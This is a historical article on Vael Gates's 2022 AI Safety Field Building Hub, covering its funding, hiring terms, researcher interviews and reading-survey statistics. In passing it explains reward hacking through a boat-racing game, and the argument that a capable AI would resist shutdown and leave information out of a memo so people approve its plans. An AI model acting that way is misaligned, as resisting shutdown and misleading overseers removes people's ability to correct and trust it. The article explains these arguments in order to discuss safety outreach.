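# The AI Safety Field Building Hub: its founding by Vael Gates and its aims

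## How Vael Gates came to start the Hub

The AI Safety Field Building Hub was a small project that aimed to interest established machine learning researchers in the safety of advanced AI, and to give people who wanted to do such outreach a project, a mentor and pay. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, launched it on 28 July 2022 with a forum post, *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022), and closed it about six months later. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), Gates describes personally doing a lot of the writing, operations and data analysis, and hiring people for single projects. The main funder was the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund then only a few months old. Gates and collaborators wrote most of the record of the Hub, so the reasons given for it and the assessments of it are largely theirs.

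The Hub is easy to confuse with the AI Safety Hub, a separate British organisation led by Julia Karbing. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $203,959 for the AI Safety Hub's start-up costs and contractors.

### Field-building, alignment and effective altruism

Field-building means bringing people, money and institutions into a research field, rather than doing the research. Gates defines it on a personal website as "enabling and growing" the technical and governance communities that work on AI safety. It can include teaching a course, recruiting, running a fellowship or maintaining a website. In 2022 Gates often called much the same thing "community building".

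Gates most wanted to grow the part of AI safety called AI alignment, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines as the task of making AI systems reliably do what humans want. In *Risks from Advanced AI* (2022), Gates used a boat-racing video game to explain the difficulty to a Stanford audience. The designers wanted an AI to win the race but rewarded it for points, so it learned to circle in one corner of the course, collecting bonuses without finishing. With a game, the designers can fix the reward and try again.

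The worry is that this stops working with a very capable system. According to the instrumental incentives argument, such a system has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, whatever its goal, because it can achieve almost no goal once it is off. Gates quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the argument holds, people might get only one attempt at giving a powerful system the right goal, so the research has to come first. Gates thought far too few people were doing it.

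Most of the Hub's audience, staff and money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their careers and donations. Many EAs (as members call themselves), including Gates, put a high priority on risks that could end or permanently damage human civilisation. Gates published nearly everything about the Hub on the movement's online forum.

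### From cognitive science to community building

Gates earned a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, focusing on computational cognitive science. They built mathematical models of how people collaborate and tested them in experiments. They also did some research with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on AI safety. In May 2021 CHAI (2021) announced that Gates would move to Stanford that autumn for a joint fellowship at HAI, an institute that studies artificial intelligence, and the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Gates planned an ethnography of AI researchers, but was "still determining the scope" and asking for people to interview, according to the profile CISAC published with its list of new fellows.

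Gates first tried to bring newcomers into the field that September, when they offered in *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks* (2021) to mentor undergraduates on research questions involving both social science and AI risk. About 30 people wrote in, which surprised Gates, and many were willing to work without pay or course credit. Eight joined a two-month programme of nine hours a week, with a weekly half-hour meeting for each student or group. Halfway through, Gates reported enjoying the programme but was unsure about repeating it because of the time it took.

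The Hub began during Gates's Stanford fellowship, probably near its end. Gates's announcement includes the phrase "currently a postdoc at Stanford". But Stanford's biographical page, *Vael Gates*, refers to a single "postdoctoral fellowship year", and CISAC's list of 2022–23 fellows includes three of the previous year's postdocs but not Gates. Unless HAI extended its half of the arrangement, the fellowship probably ended around the summer of 2022, and Gates ran most of the Hub's six months without it.

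Eight days before the launch, Gates published a long post about their own job search, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research...* (2022). Irving and Askell had argued three years earlier that AI safety needed social scientists to run experiments with human participants. Gates, who closely fitted that description, guessed that there were between zero and two job openings a year for such work. Gates had spent about five years looking for a way to contribute before finding community building, which they called "obviously the best fit" because it suited their interest in understanding people, was flexible, and seemed to have a lot of potential impact. They also warned that community builders who only recruit more community builders are running something like a pyramid scheme, because the work has no value unless someone at the end of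 the chain does research or policy.

Some commenters disagreed with the pessimism about research jobs. One imagined AI safety taking on 5,000 or more social scientists over the next 30 years. Another, who had worked on AI policy for the British government, had found sociologists "massively useful" there. Gates replied that the post described the jobs available in 2022. That is a fair defence, and it also explains why Gates started the Hub, which was the kind of job Gates wrote of having "made up" before succeeding.

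### The interviews and their lessons

Gates had a set of interviews to build on. In February and March 2022, following a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers over video, presenting the arguments for risk from advanced AI and asking what each person thought of them. Gates saw the interviews as both research and outreach, since each one reached someone who might act on the arguments.

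The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaking fund within effective altruism, contributed $9,900 in February. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives the grant's purpose as a study of AI researchers' perceptions of safety. Gates did 86 of the interviews as an academic study under university ethics review and the other 11 outside the university. The stated purpose could fit either group of interviews, and it is unclear how the grant was divided between them.

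Gates published the 11 transcripts first, on 9 May, in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). Gates had no analysis ready but wanted people planning similar projects to get a feel for such conversations. The few paragraphs of personal notes published with the transcripts already contain much of the Hub's later approach.

Gates worried that young EAs sometimes pictured AI researchers as "young, influenceable proto-EAs". Gates wrote that people differ a good deal in how sympathetic they are to safety arguments, and that an argument that convinces an EA may not persuade someone with other values. Older researchers with established careers also have a more developed view of the world, and a new idea has to fit into that view before it changes anything. That takes a dialogue with the particular person, and more care than most people would expect at first.

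The other lesson was that the interviewer matters, as well as the arguments. Gates compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are. Gates suspected that an interviewer has to be something of an insider, though a graduate student or a colleague might qualify as well as a professor. They thought it had helped that they were noticeably friendly, knew the arguments reasonably well, and had some standing as a Stanford postdoc who had done AI work at Berkeley.

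These are one interviewer's impressions. Nobody held the same conversations with a brusque interviewer, or with one who lacked a Stanford address, so it is unclear how much manner or affiliation mattered. In a comment on the post, Gates recalled a response rate usually below 5 per cent among the conference authors, and thought the people who did reply tended to be friendly and sociable, with time to spare or a use for the fee. The average researcher is presumably harder to win over. If so, the advice about patience matters more, but one-to-one conversation also looks like a slower way to change a whole field.

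One reader of the post concluded instead that AI safety people were the insular ones. The commenter thought many AI researchers already knew the arguments and held more nuanced views than they got credit for. Gates replied that this described the five people Gates had picked individually, who had thought about alignment "uncommonly much". Most of the conference authors had not heard of alignment or thought much about the world 50 years ahead.

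By May, Gates was already looking for someone to take over the interviews. As an introvert, they found interviewing tiring, and they expected to run out of time for it. They asked anyone who was friendly, conscientious and well versed in the arguments, and who had some way of reaching researchers, to get in touch. But if the interviewer's manner and standing matter as much as Gates believed, somebody else might not be able to do the job. Testing whether they could became one of the Hub's first proposed projects.

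On 1 June Gates presented interim results at an online Stanford HAI seminar, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022). They invited anyone to reuse the first 23 minutes, an introduction to the case for AI risk, without crediting them. They also said that the alignment community was growing more slowly than the effort to make AI more capable, and that most of the researchers they had interviewed were not very interested in switching fields.

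### Money for newcomers

The AI safety field was growing fast, though. Bergal and colleagues counted an average of 35 applications a month to the LTFF in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Money was fairly easy to get for most of 2022. When the fund raised its standards at the end of that year, its managers estimated that the new standards would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier in the year.

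A much bigger source of funding had appeared by then. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the FTX cryptocurrency business, opened to the public in late February 2022. In its mid-year update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including some $20 million for AI. By comparison, the LTFF recommended $13 million across all its causes in the 16 months to April 2023. The Future Fund also gave more than 100 people their own grantmaking budgets and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It operated until FTX collapsed in November 2022.

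The field that received all this money was tiny. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community*, drawing on a count by Stephen McAleese, puts it at an estimated 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work. A programme that produced a few dozen new researchers could make a visible difference, and funders backed several such programmes.

| Programme or grant, 2022 | Amount | Who it was for | Source |
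| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SERI MATS | $316,000 | Junior alignment researchers, for eight weeks with a mentor | Bergal and colleagues |
| CHERI summer residence | $134,532 | Students | Bergal and colleagues |
| Internships under Julia Karbing | $60,000 | Oxford students | Bergal and colleagues |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | Up to 100 students, for nine weeks | FTX Future Fund |
| Summer research and study, more than 20 grants | $3,000–20,000 each | University students | FTX Future Fund |

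Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) is another such grant, providing about $1.84 million over five years for the doctoral studies of eleven machine learning researchers. SERI MATS, which got its LTFF money in June, has done well since. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the organisation it became, says it has supported 446 researchers.

Marius Hobbhahn's grant was closer to what Gates had in mind. In May the LTFF gave Hobbhahn $50,000 to pilot a programme that would approach promising people and nudge them into AI safety faster. Much like the later Hub, it was one person's field-building experiment, though it is unclear from the fund's one-line description whether the promising people were students or professors.

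Some money did go to established academics. The Future Fund gave $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators, and it paid for prizes at two of the big machine learning conferences. These grants rewarded safety-related work, but none of them paid anyone to talk to researchers who had never considered the subject, as Gates had been doing since February. The grant lists mostly support Gates's claim in the July announcement that outreach to older groups was "relatively neglected". The announcement also complained that people who might do such field-building had to find mentorship, funding and a project on their own, while would-be safety researchers could apply to half a dozen programmes for all three.

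## What the July 2022 announcement proposed

### A gap in support for field-builders

Gates asked how would-be field-builders without a programme to join could tell which projects were most promising, or show a good track record when they applied for funding. The second question is more difficult, because people usually build a track record on funded work.

Akash Wasil, another field-builder, described much the same gap that September in *Apply for mentorship in AI Safety field-building* (2022). Wasil had met organisers of university groups who wanted advice on their plans but did not know where to get it. Those far from the movement's main centres often had not heard of organisations and funders that insiders took for granted. Some were nervous about contacting experienced field-builders, who seemed very busy and often were. Wasil thought that nobody had organised mentoring mainly because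 experienced people were so busy, and that few people felt qualified to do it. If so, experienced people's time was scarcer than money, which was fairly easy to get that summer. The Hub would add the time of one person, who also had their own projects to finish.

### The terms on offer

Gates wrote that the Hub might one day become a separate organisation, but for the moment, "I'm looking to hire people to work for me." Contractors would work remotely, each on a single project. Gates would review the arrangement after two months and could then renew it, or help a contractor who had taken charge of a project to find other funding.

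The Hub would pay $30 to $40 an hour, equivalent to $60,000 to $80,000 a year, and Gates was open to paying substantially more. It would also cover a project's costs. Gates expected to ask for at least ten hours a week for eight weeks, so the smallest job would have paid about $2,400 to $3,200, close to the smallest of the Future Fund's summer grants to students.

Some contractors would work closely with Gates at the start and at important decisions, and then run the project on their own. Others would stay under Gates's supervision indefinitely, particularly where a mistake could do harm. Gates also wanted an executive assistant, at a higher pay rate, to help with everything. Some jobs were mostly operations or writing, while others involved dealing with people or updating websites.

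Applicants needed to be competent generalists who would stick with a project for months or years. They also needed to have read, or have a plan to read, the main texts in the technical curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The application process consisted of a form, followed by a video interview and a trial task. Gates offered $200 for nominating a candidate.

Effective altruist organisations could also send the Hub field-building projects that they had no time for. Gates promised to try to get these done if they fitted the Hub's priorities and people, and suggested sending low-risk projects that needed no special privacy.

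These terms look more like a job than a training programme. Gates promised the sort of mentorship that research programmes provide, but also wanted the projects done well and fairly quickly, and planned to be "pretty selective". Newcomers with no track record, whose difficulties Gates had described, might have struggled to get in. Gates still urged hesitant people to apply, since impostor syndrome was common in the community and they might be among the best candidates. Mentoring was one of the aims Gates later gave up.

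### The theory of impact

In a note under the project list, Gates wrote that the ultimate goal was to get more very talented people into alignment research. Gates thought the field was neglecting recruitment at PhD level and above. People at that stage are less willing than college students to change careers unless a lot of infrastructure is already in place, so Gates expected that the whole AI research community would need to become more accepting of alignment. If its members took the safety arguments more seriously, safety research would bring more prestige and better chances of advancement, and established researchers would have less to lose by doing it.

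Forum posts from the time, like that year's grants, give some support to the claim of neglect. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* collects posts from mid-2022 that include the launch of a Harvard AI Safety Team, a case for AI safety groups at universities, and lessons from setting up a student group at Oxford. Gates offered less support for the other claims. They gave a reason why older researchers would be harder to move, but no data. They wrote "I expect" about the need for wider acceptance and said that their sense of what was impactful drew on "these intuitions". Those intuitions were informed, since Gates had just interviewed 97 researchers, but Gates cited no result from the interviews. Gates also didn't explain how talking to individual researchers would change what universities and conferences reward.

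Some independent evidence came in October 2022 from *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, in which Marius Hobbhahn described 100 to 200 conversations, from short chats to invited talks, mostly with doctoral students. The LTFF had funded his own outreach pilot in May. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive. Doctoral students were mostly interested, but many had already committed to a research direction and could not see how to work on safety without substantial risk. They needed publications and citations, and they knew that many academics did not consider AI safety a serious subject. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, though Hobbhahn had spoken to only a few of them.

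That fits Gates's account of why senior people don't switch, but it is less encouraging about outreach as the remedy. Hobbhahn found that even people who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem, and knew how they could contribute, "rarely change their actions". Many preferred to describe their existing research so that it sounded more like safety. Hobbhahn knew of people who had entered the field because of these conversations, but didn't say how many.

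Hobbhahn also made an argument that Gates had left out. Academics who never switch to AI safety still review papers, make funding decisions and teach the next generation, so it matters whether they think the subject is reasonable. A conversation therefore has some value even if the researcher goes straight back to their old work, and many small changes of opinion could plausibly add up to a change in incentives. But some of the change Gates wanted was coming without any outreach. Hobbhahn had found such conversations getting easier for several years, and thought one reason was that AI had become good enough for people to picture the danger.

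Another objection was that the field could not absorb the people it already attracted. That September, Wasil published a list of project ideas, *AI Safety field-building projects I'd like to see* (2022). One commenter had asked a SERI MATS organiser whether there could be a second such programme, and the organiser had replied that only one would survive, because only about 15 people could do the mentoring. Wasil answered that many moderately experienced researchers could already take on students, and that other forms of training might need fewer mentors. The shortage seems to me a better argument for Gates's approach than against it, since an established researcher needs less supervision than an undergraduate and might eventually supervise others. Gates did not make this argument in the announcement.

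Gates's interest in the wider research community also led them to favour recruiting a broader range of people to alignment. In a comment on another post, they supported including people who wanted to work in academia or industry and had no interest in the rationalist community, which is closely tied to effective altruism. Some people instead wanted newcomers to be the sort who enjoy LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. Gates rarely included rationalist material in the reading they sent to researchers.

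### The project list

The first proposal was to hold one-on-one conversations with AI researchers. Gates thought they might be "uniquely suited" to this for several reasons, some of which they had set out in May. The Hub would test whether academics below postdoctoral level could also hold conversations that did more good than harm on average, with training and "a good narrative umbrella".

The umbrella probably meant a respectable account of who was writing and why, though Gates did not define it. Gates had invited researchers to the earlier interviews as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow studying how active AI researchers saw their field. The email resembled a standard invitation to a paid academic survey and did not mention AI safety. A contractor working from home for a new organisation would have needed a different introduction. Gates strongly preferred candidates with some standing in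 academia or industry and wanted people who were friendly and tactful about status.

Gates called this the "highest-risk" project on the list and said they would not be surprised to quickly decide it was a bad idea. They also hoped to try pairing alignment researchers with selected researchers from elsewhere in AI. That would remove most worries about the interviewer's standing and knowledge, but it would use the time of people already in short supply.

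Two projects that later became the Hub's main work were already under way. One was an analysis of the interview transcripts, including a catalogue of common objections to the idea that AGI is a risk and common misunderstandings of that idea. Gates thought the analysis might lead to an academic publication. In the other project, Gates was sending AI researchers existing arguments about AI and asking for criticism.

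Several more projects came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and field-building. CAIS wanted help with safety workshops and "unconferences", informal meetings where the participants set the agenda, at the major AI conferences. It also wanted people to translate safety-related papers into Chinese and to get an overview of AI research in China. Gates was very interested in China and invited other ideas. Wasil also included China on the September list, but recommended starting with research and careful pilots by people fluent in Mandarin. Wasil had heard that leaders in effective altruism neglected China because they did not understand it well enough to judge an outreach strategy.

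The remaining ideas were much vaguer. Gates offered to help with field-building inside OpenAI and DeepMind, perhaps by taking over logistics, but did not know what efforts existed there. Gates also had thoughts about a film on AI safety and wanted to hear from anyone with connections. They were also interested in supporting a scheme to pair graduate students with AI researchers at the same institution.

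The conference workshops fit the theory of impact best. A workshop at a major conference gives researchers somewhere to present safety work that their colleagues will recognise, which directly changes their incentives. Hobbhahn found that papers and workshops with academic standing helped a great deal, whereas doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously. But the workshops were run by CAIS, and the Hub would only have helped. The projects Gates had developed personally were mostly about what researchers thought, and would affect their incentives only indirectly, if enough of them changed their minds.

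### Downside risk and selective hiring

Gates worried that outreach could backfire and leave a researcher less receptive to AI safety. Gates thought this risk was potentially greater with researchers than with university students, and said the two groups' cultures also differed substantially. They gave no example of outreach going wrong.

Hobbhahn found that people were less likely to take the subject seriously when the conversation opened with human extinction. Listeners who could not see how AI might cause extinction tended to suspect that the claim was a bid for attention. A professor who comes away thinking that AI safety is a field of alarmists may later review its papers and advise students against joining it, while an undergraduate with the same impression has less power to do damage.

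This worry explains much of how Gates planned to run the Hub. Gates would be "restrictive with hiring and training" and would personally supervise people on the riskier projects. On 12 September Gates replied to Wasil's list, which named the Hub as one of two new organisations that might do outreach to experienced researchers. Gates urged suitable people to apply but thought most "will not be a good fit for this role", because experienced researchers have more complicated status hierarchies than outsiders first see. Gates also warned against unilateral action. Wasil likewise told readers to consult community-builders and safety researchers before approaching senior people, but added that people disagreed about how to weigh the risks against the benefits.

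Hobbhahn's experience is some evidence that Gates was too cautious. Hobbhahn was a doctoral student, below the rank Gates was unsure about, but still had mostly positive conversations and recommended having lots of them. These were mostly with other doctoral students, however, so it remained unclear whether Gates was too cautious about senior researchers. Hobbhahn suspected that professors were more dismissive partly because of the difference in power and experience, which is close to the problem Gates had in mind.

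Gates also posted the announcement on LessWrong, where a commenter suggested one-on-one conversations with top mathematicians, or with people openly trying to build AGI, such as the programmer John Carmack. Gates liked the idea of reaching top researchers in similar fields but said the bottleneck was finding people who were good at these conversations. Gates was no longer holding these conversations personally, so the first project on the list depended entirely on new recruits, and Gates expected most people to be unsuitable.

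### The response in 2022

Readers received the announcement warmly, though few commented. It has 126 points on the EA Forum, two fewer than the Harvard AI Safety Team's launch post from a month earlier, and 49 on LessWrong. These scores don't measure how many people wanted the jobs, and Gates did not report the number of applicants in the retrospective.

Sawyer Bernath, then executive director of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), called Gates "one of the better people to be launching it" and offered to talk about where their work overlapped. Gates replied that contacting BERI was already planned. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI provides free services to university research groups working on existential risk. Andrew Critch, who had suggested the interviews to Gates, founded BERI.

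Another commenter suggested three uses for the interview data: identifying which research behaviours people considered safe or unsafe and what influenced them, mapping who influenced whom in AI research, and sorting researchers into types by how open they were to discussing safety, then basing an outreach strategy on those types. Gates thought the data could help only with the sorting, and that the other two ideas would need differently designed interviews.

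Wasil's list of 11 projects drew more debate about whether new efforts like the Hub were a good idea. One commenter thought most people would do better to join an existing project, because reasonably competent people were already attempting almost everything on the list. Wasil disagreed, guessing that if three to seven teams worked on a problem, at most two would succeed. Another commenter asked what a separate project would add, given that Gates was already focused on experienced researchers. Wasil had written in the list that the Hub and CAIS were both fairly new, and that more people should support or compete with them.

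Gates kept a running list of such posts in the announcement's comments. It later included *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem*, by Ryan Kidd of SERI MATS, who thought that SERI MATS, CAIS and other existing projects could "urgently absorb" good managers and operations staff. This supports Gates's view that the field needed more non-researchers, but it also suggests that many of them could have found work without a hub.

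Gates was still asking for applicants on 31 October but stopped hiring on 12 November, after FTX collapsed. The offer had been open for about 15 weeks.

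## The Hub's two main projects, an interview analysis and a reading survey

Most of the Hub's work went into two projects that were already under way when it opened. One was an analysis of Gates's interviews, and the other was a survey in which researchers read and rated introductory texts about AI safety.

### The interviews

The Hub contributed to the interview project only after Gates had finished the interviews. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang labelled the common responses in each transcript, and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the labels statistically. Other helpers anonymised 72 more transcripts for release, bringing the total to 83. Michael Keenan led the development of a website, AI Risk Discussions, to host all of this material.

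Gates spoke to each person over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes and paid them for their time. Ninety-two of the 97 were authors from the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and the other five were experts whom people had recommended. The website's *Interviews* page describes the 92 as "randomly selected". Gates may have invited people at random, but very few accepted, so the 92 were not a random sample. Gates did at least leave AI safety out of the invitation, which avoided attracting people who already cared about it.

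The interviewees were mostly young, with a median age of about 30. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, and only five were associate or full professors. Most met Gates's aim of reaching people at doctoral level and above, but the interviews provide little evidence about senior professors, whom Marius Hobbhahn had found the most dismissive.

Gates began by asking what people hoped and feared from AI, then described the progress made since 2012 and asked whether AI would ever be able to do all current human jobs. The next two questions involved an imaginary AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a mathematical goal, and Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would therefore pursue something slightly different from what their designers intended, and whether that would be dangerous.

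In the instrumental incentives argument, an AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs people to approve a one-page memo, so it leaves out information that might lead them to refuse. Gates asked interviewees whether capable systems would have a reason to behave this way, and asked some of them whether they would work on alignment.

### What the researchers thought

Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point in the interview that AGI would eventually arrive. Of these, 32 per cent thought it would take less than 50 years, 40 per cent expected it in 50 to 200 years, and 28 per cent gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. The 22 per cent who thought it would never happen mostly didn't see current progress in AI leading to it. Most interviewees (76 per cent) had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

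The interviewees were fairly evenly split on both the alignment argument and the instrumental incentives argument. Shermohammed counted 55 people as accepting each one, but these totals include anyone who called the argument valid at any point. At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation.

A common objection to the alignment argument was that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI, though the answers grouped under this label varied widely. Some people pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, which they thought limits how much worse AI could make things. Others expected testing to catch faults before release, or thought that designers would choose a safer objective or that alignment did not have to be perfect.

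Interviewees raised similar objections to the instrumental incentives argument, mainly that designers would not create a goal that produced such incentives and that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. The first objection works only if designers can find a goal that being switched off would not interfere with, which people worried about the problem think is difficult. The second depends on the supervisors noticing what is missing from the memo. Seventeen interviewees were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

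Thirteen of the 55 people with a recorded answer were potentially interested in alignment research. Almost all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. People who weren't interested often had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. These answers support Gates's theory of impact better than anything in the July announcement, because the researchers themselves said what kept them from switching.

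The figure of 13 out of 55 probably overstates the interest, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. If none of the other 42 interviewees was interested, the share falls from 24 to 13 per cent. The labelling was also fairly rough. Huang did most of it, with some help and corrections from Gates, and nobody checked all of it a second time.

### A later survey of experts

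All of this happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), covered 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the main ones into statements for respondents to rate.

Familiarity with alignment seems to have grown a lot. In Gates's interviews, 59 per cent of participants had never heard of it. In Field's survey, only 30 per cent of the academics had never heard of it or knew only the name. But only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

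Fewer people knew about instrumental convergence, the general idea behind the instrumental incentives argument. Of all respondents, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent knew no more than its name. Even so, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, while 35 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

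About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Gates hoped to increase approval of safety as a subject, and many respondents evidently approved of it while doubting the danger.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. In Gates's interviews, people who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the alignment argument. Introducing more researchers to the ideas might therefore persuade fewer of them than Field's explanation implies.

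### Five months later

On 29 July 2022, the day after launching the Hub, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask for permission to publish their transcripts. The other 11 had already agreed. The email also included two yes-or-no questions, about whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs and whether it had caused them to do anything new at work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 per cent) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15 per cent) reported a new action.

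Those numbers are high for a conversation of an hour or less, but they are self-reported, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed. Some people's views might have changed by July anyway. A "yes" also doesn't show which way someone's beliefs changed. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of everyone else. Shermohammed took this to mean that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting, but some may instead have come away with firmer objections.

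None of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research reported a new action. The 12 people who reported one had either said no to such research or had no recorded answer. This could be chance. Seven of the 28 people who had said no reported an action, compared with none of the 11 interested people who replied. If seven people were picked at random from those 39, all seven would be people who had said no about 8 per cent of the time. Still, the result gives no reason to treat interest expressed in an interview as a sign that someone will act. Hobbhahn had also found that agreement rarely led to action.

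### Predicting who would be interested

Gates wanted to know whether facts about a researcher, such as their field or seniority, could predict how a conversation would go. They spent more than 40 hours on the question and concluded that it was mostly impossible to predict whose beliefs would change. The best predictor was whether the person said during the interview that they had changed their mind, which had a correlation of 0.49 with later reporting a lasting effect. This is useful to an interviewer, although the two responses measure nearly the same thing.

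Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. The correlation was 0.37, with a p-value of 0.002, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear in about one in 500 tests if there were no real relationship. But Shermohammed's analysis compared roughly 350 pairs of researcher characteristics and responses. Chance alone would produce about 18 results below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the analysis found 26. The simplest correction for so many tests would require a p-value below about 0.00014, far lower than the university result's. Shermohammed warned that it would not be fair to call these results significant.

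The Hub also supported Ash Jafari's *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which drew on a much larger survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Jafari found that people with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. In Gates's interviews, age made little difference, and more frequently cited researchers were more likely to accept the arguments. It is unclear from the two datasets whether senior people are harder to convince.

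Gates warned that the data on fields was chaotic, but still planned to approach more specialists in reinforcement learning and statistical inference and fewer in computer vision. Gates also concluded that outreach should offer researchers concrete problems close to their existing work. That advice is more reliable because it is based mainly on what people said they needed.

### An interview without an interviewer

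The website also included an interactive guide by Lukas Trötzmüller, who had separately interviewed 22 effective altruists sceptical of AI safety. Trötzmüller (2023) explains in *AI Safety Arguments* that the guide was meant to replicate the experience of Gates's interviews. It has five chapters: when AGI might arrive, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, how AI might be dangerous, and working on safety. A reader who disagrees with a chapter's argument can choose an objection, read a reply and record whether it seems plausible.

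A website can reach far more people than Gates could interview, but it cannot adjust to each reader, which Gates had thought essential to changing a researcher's mind. Trötzmüller and Gates recognised that readers had only a few objections to choose from and then got "lots of text trying to counter their arguments". They wondered whether this might create resistance and do more harm than good. Trötzmüller also thought that parts of the argument could be more rigorous. The two released the guide to effective altruists and alignment researchers to get feedback before showing it more widely.

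### The reading survey

Gates ran the reading survey with Collin Burns. They paid authors from three major machine learning conferences to spend about five hours reading and answering questions, and 28 completed the pilot. Participants rated eight items, which were by Jacob Steinhardt, Gates, Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports the results. The Hub also commissioned background documents for the project, including a summary of AGI forecasts by Kelsey Theriault and a list of alignment organisations by Austin Witte.

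Everyone read the same items in the same order. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into an overall ranking.

| Rank | Item | Place in reading order | Suggested time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (extracts) | Second | 30 minutes |
| 2 | Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | Sixth | 45 minutes |
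| 3 | Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | First, with Russell | 30 minutes for both |
| 4 | Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Seventh | 15 minutes |
| 5 | Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | First, with Bowman | 30 minutes for both |
| 6 | Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | Fifth | 30 minutes |
| 7 | Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Fourth | 30 minutes |
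| 8 | Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | Third | 30 minutes |

The researchers tended to prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers. In their comments, they repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence and "realistic" rather than "speculative" claims. They also criticised philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tended to like the three lowest-ranked items and concluded that the movement's favourite introductions might not work well for this audience.

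The gaps between neighbouring items were small. For liking, Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2 and 29 raters. One reader tested the difference by dividing it by its standard error:

t = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 1.06

A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time if the two items were equally popular. But this formula assumes that different people rated the two items. Since the same people rated both, the calculation should allow for the correlation r between their ratings, because a generous rater may score both items highly:

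t = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2² − 2 × r × 0.2 × 0.2)

The published summary does not give the correlation, r. If r was 0.5, t rises to 1.5, still below the roughly 2.05 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Significance would require r to be above about 0.73. Gates replied to the reader that they had not expected a significant difference. They had considered a fuller analysis of all three ratings but could not work out how to do it, so they published summary statistics.

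The fixed order may also have hurt Cotra's essay, which came right after Carlsmith's talk, because both argued that the danger was serious. But tiredness cannot explain the whole ranking, since Gates's talk came sixth and Carlsmith's third.

Participants also knew who had written each item. One reader suggested swapping the names, because they suspected that people call an argument "speculative" when they don't respect its author. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted they would have the money or the access to researchers to test it. Another reader asked whether Gates's talk had benefited from Gates running the survey. Gates didn't think so, because participants seemed happy to criticise the readings and their comments on the talk were mostly about its content.

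### Whether the popular texts avoided the subject

Several readers made the more basic objection that the researchers might have preferred texts with less about existential risk. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, and one reader pointed out that an article that didn't discuss AI risk at all could have won. Another worried that gentler introductions would lead people to work on topics less relevant to preventing a catastrophe. Two readers wanted the survey to include a question on how much each text had changed people's minds.

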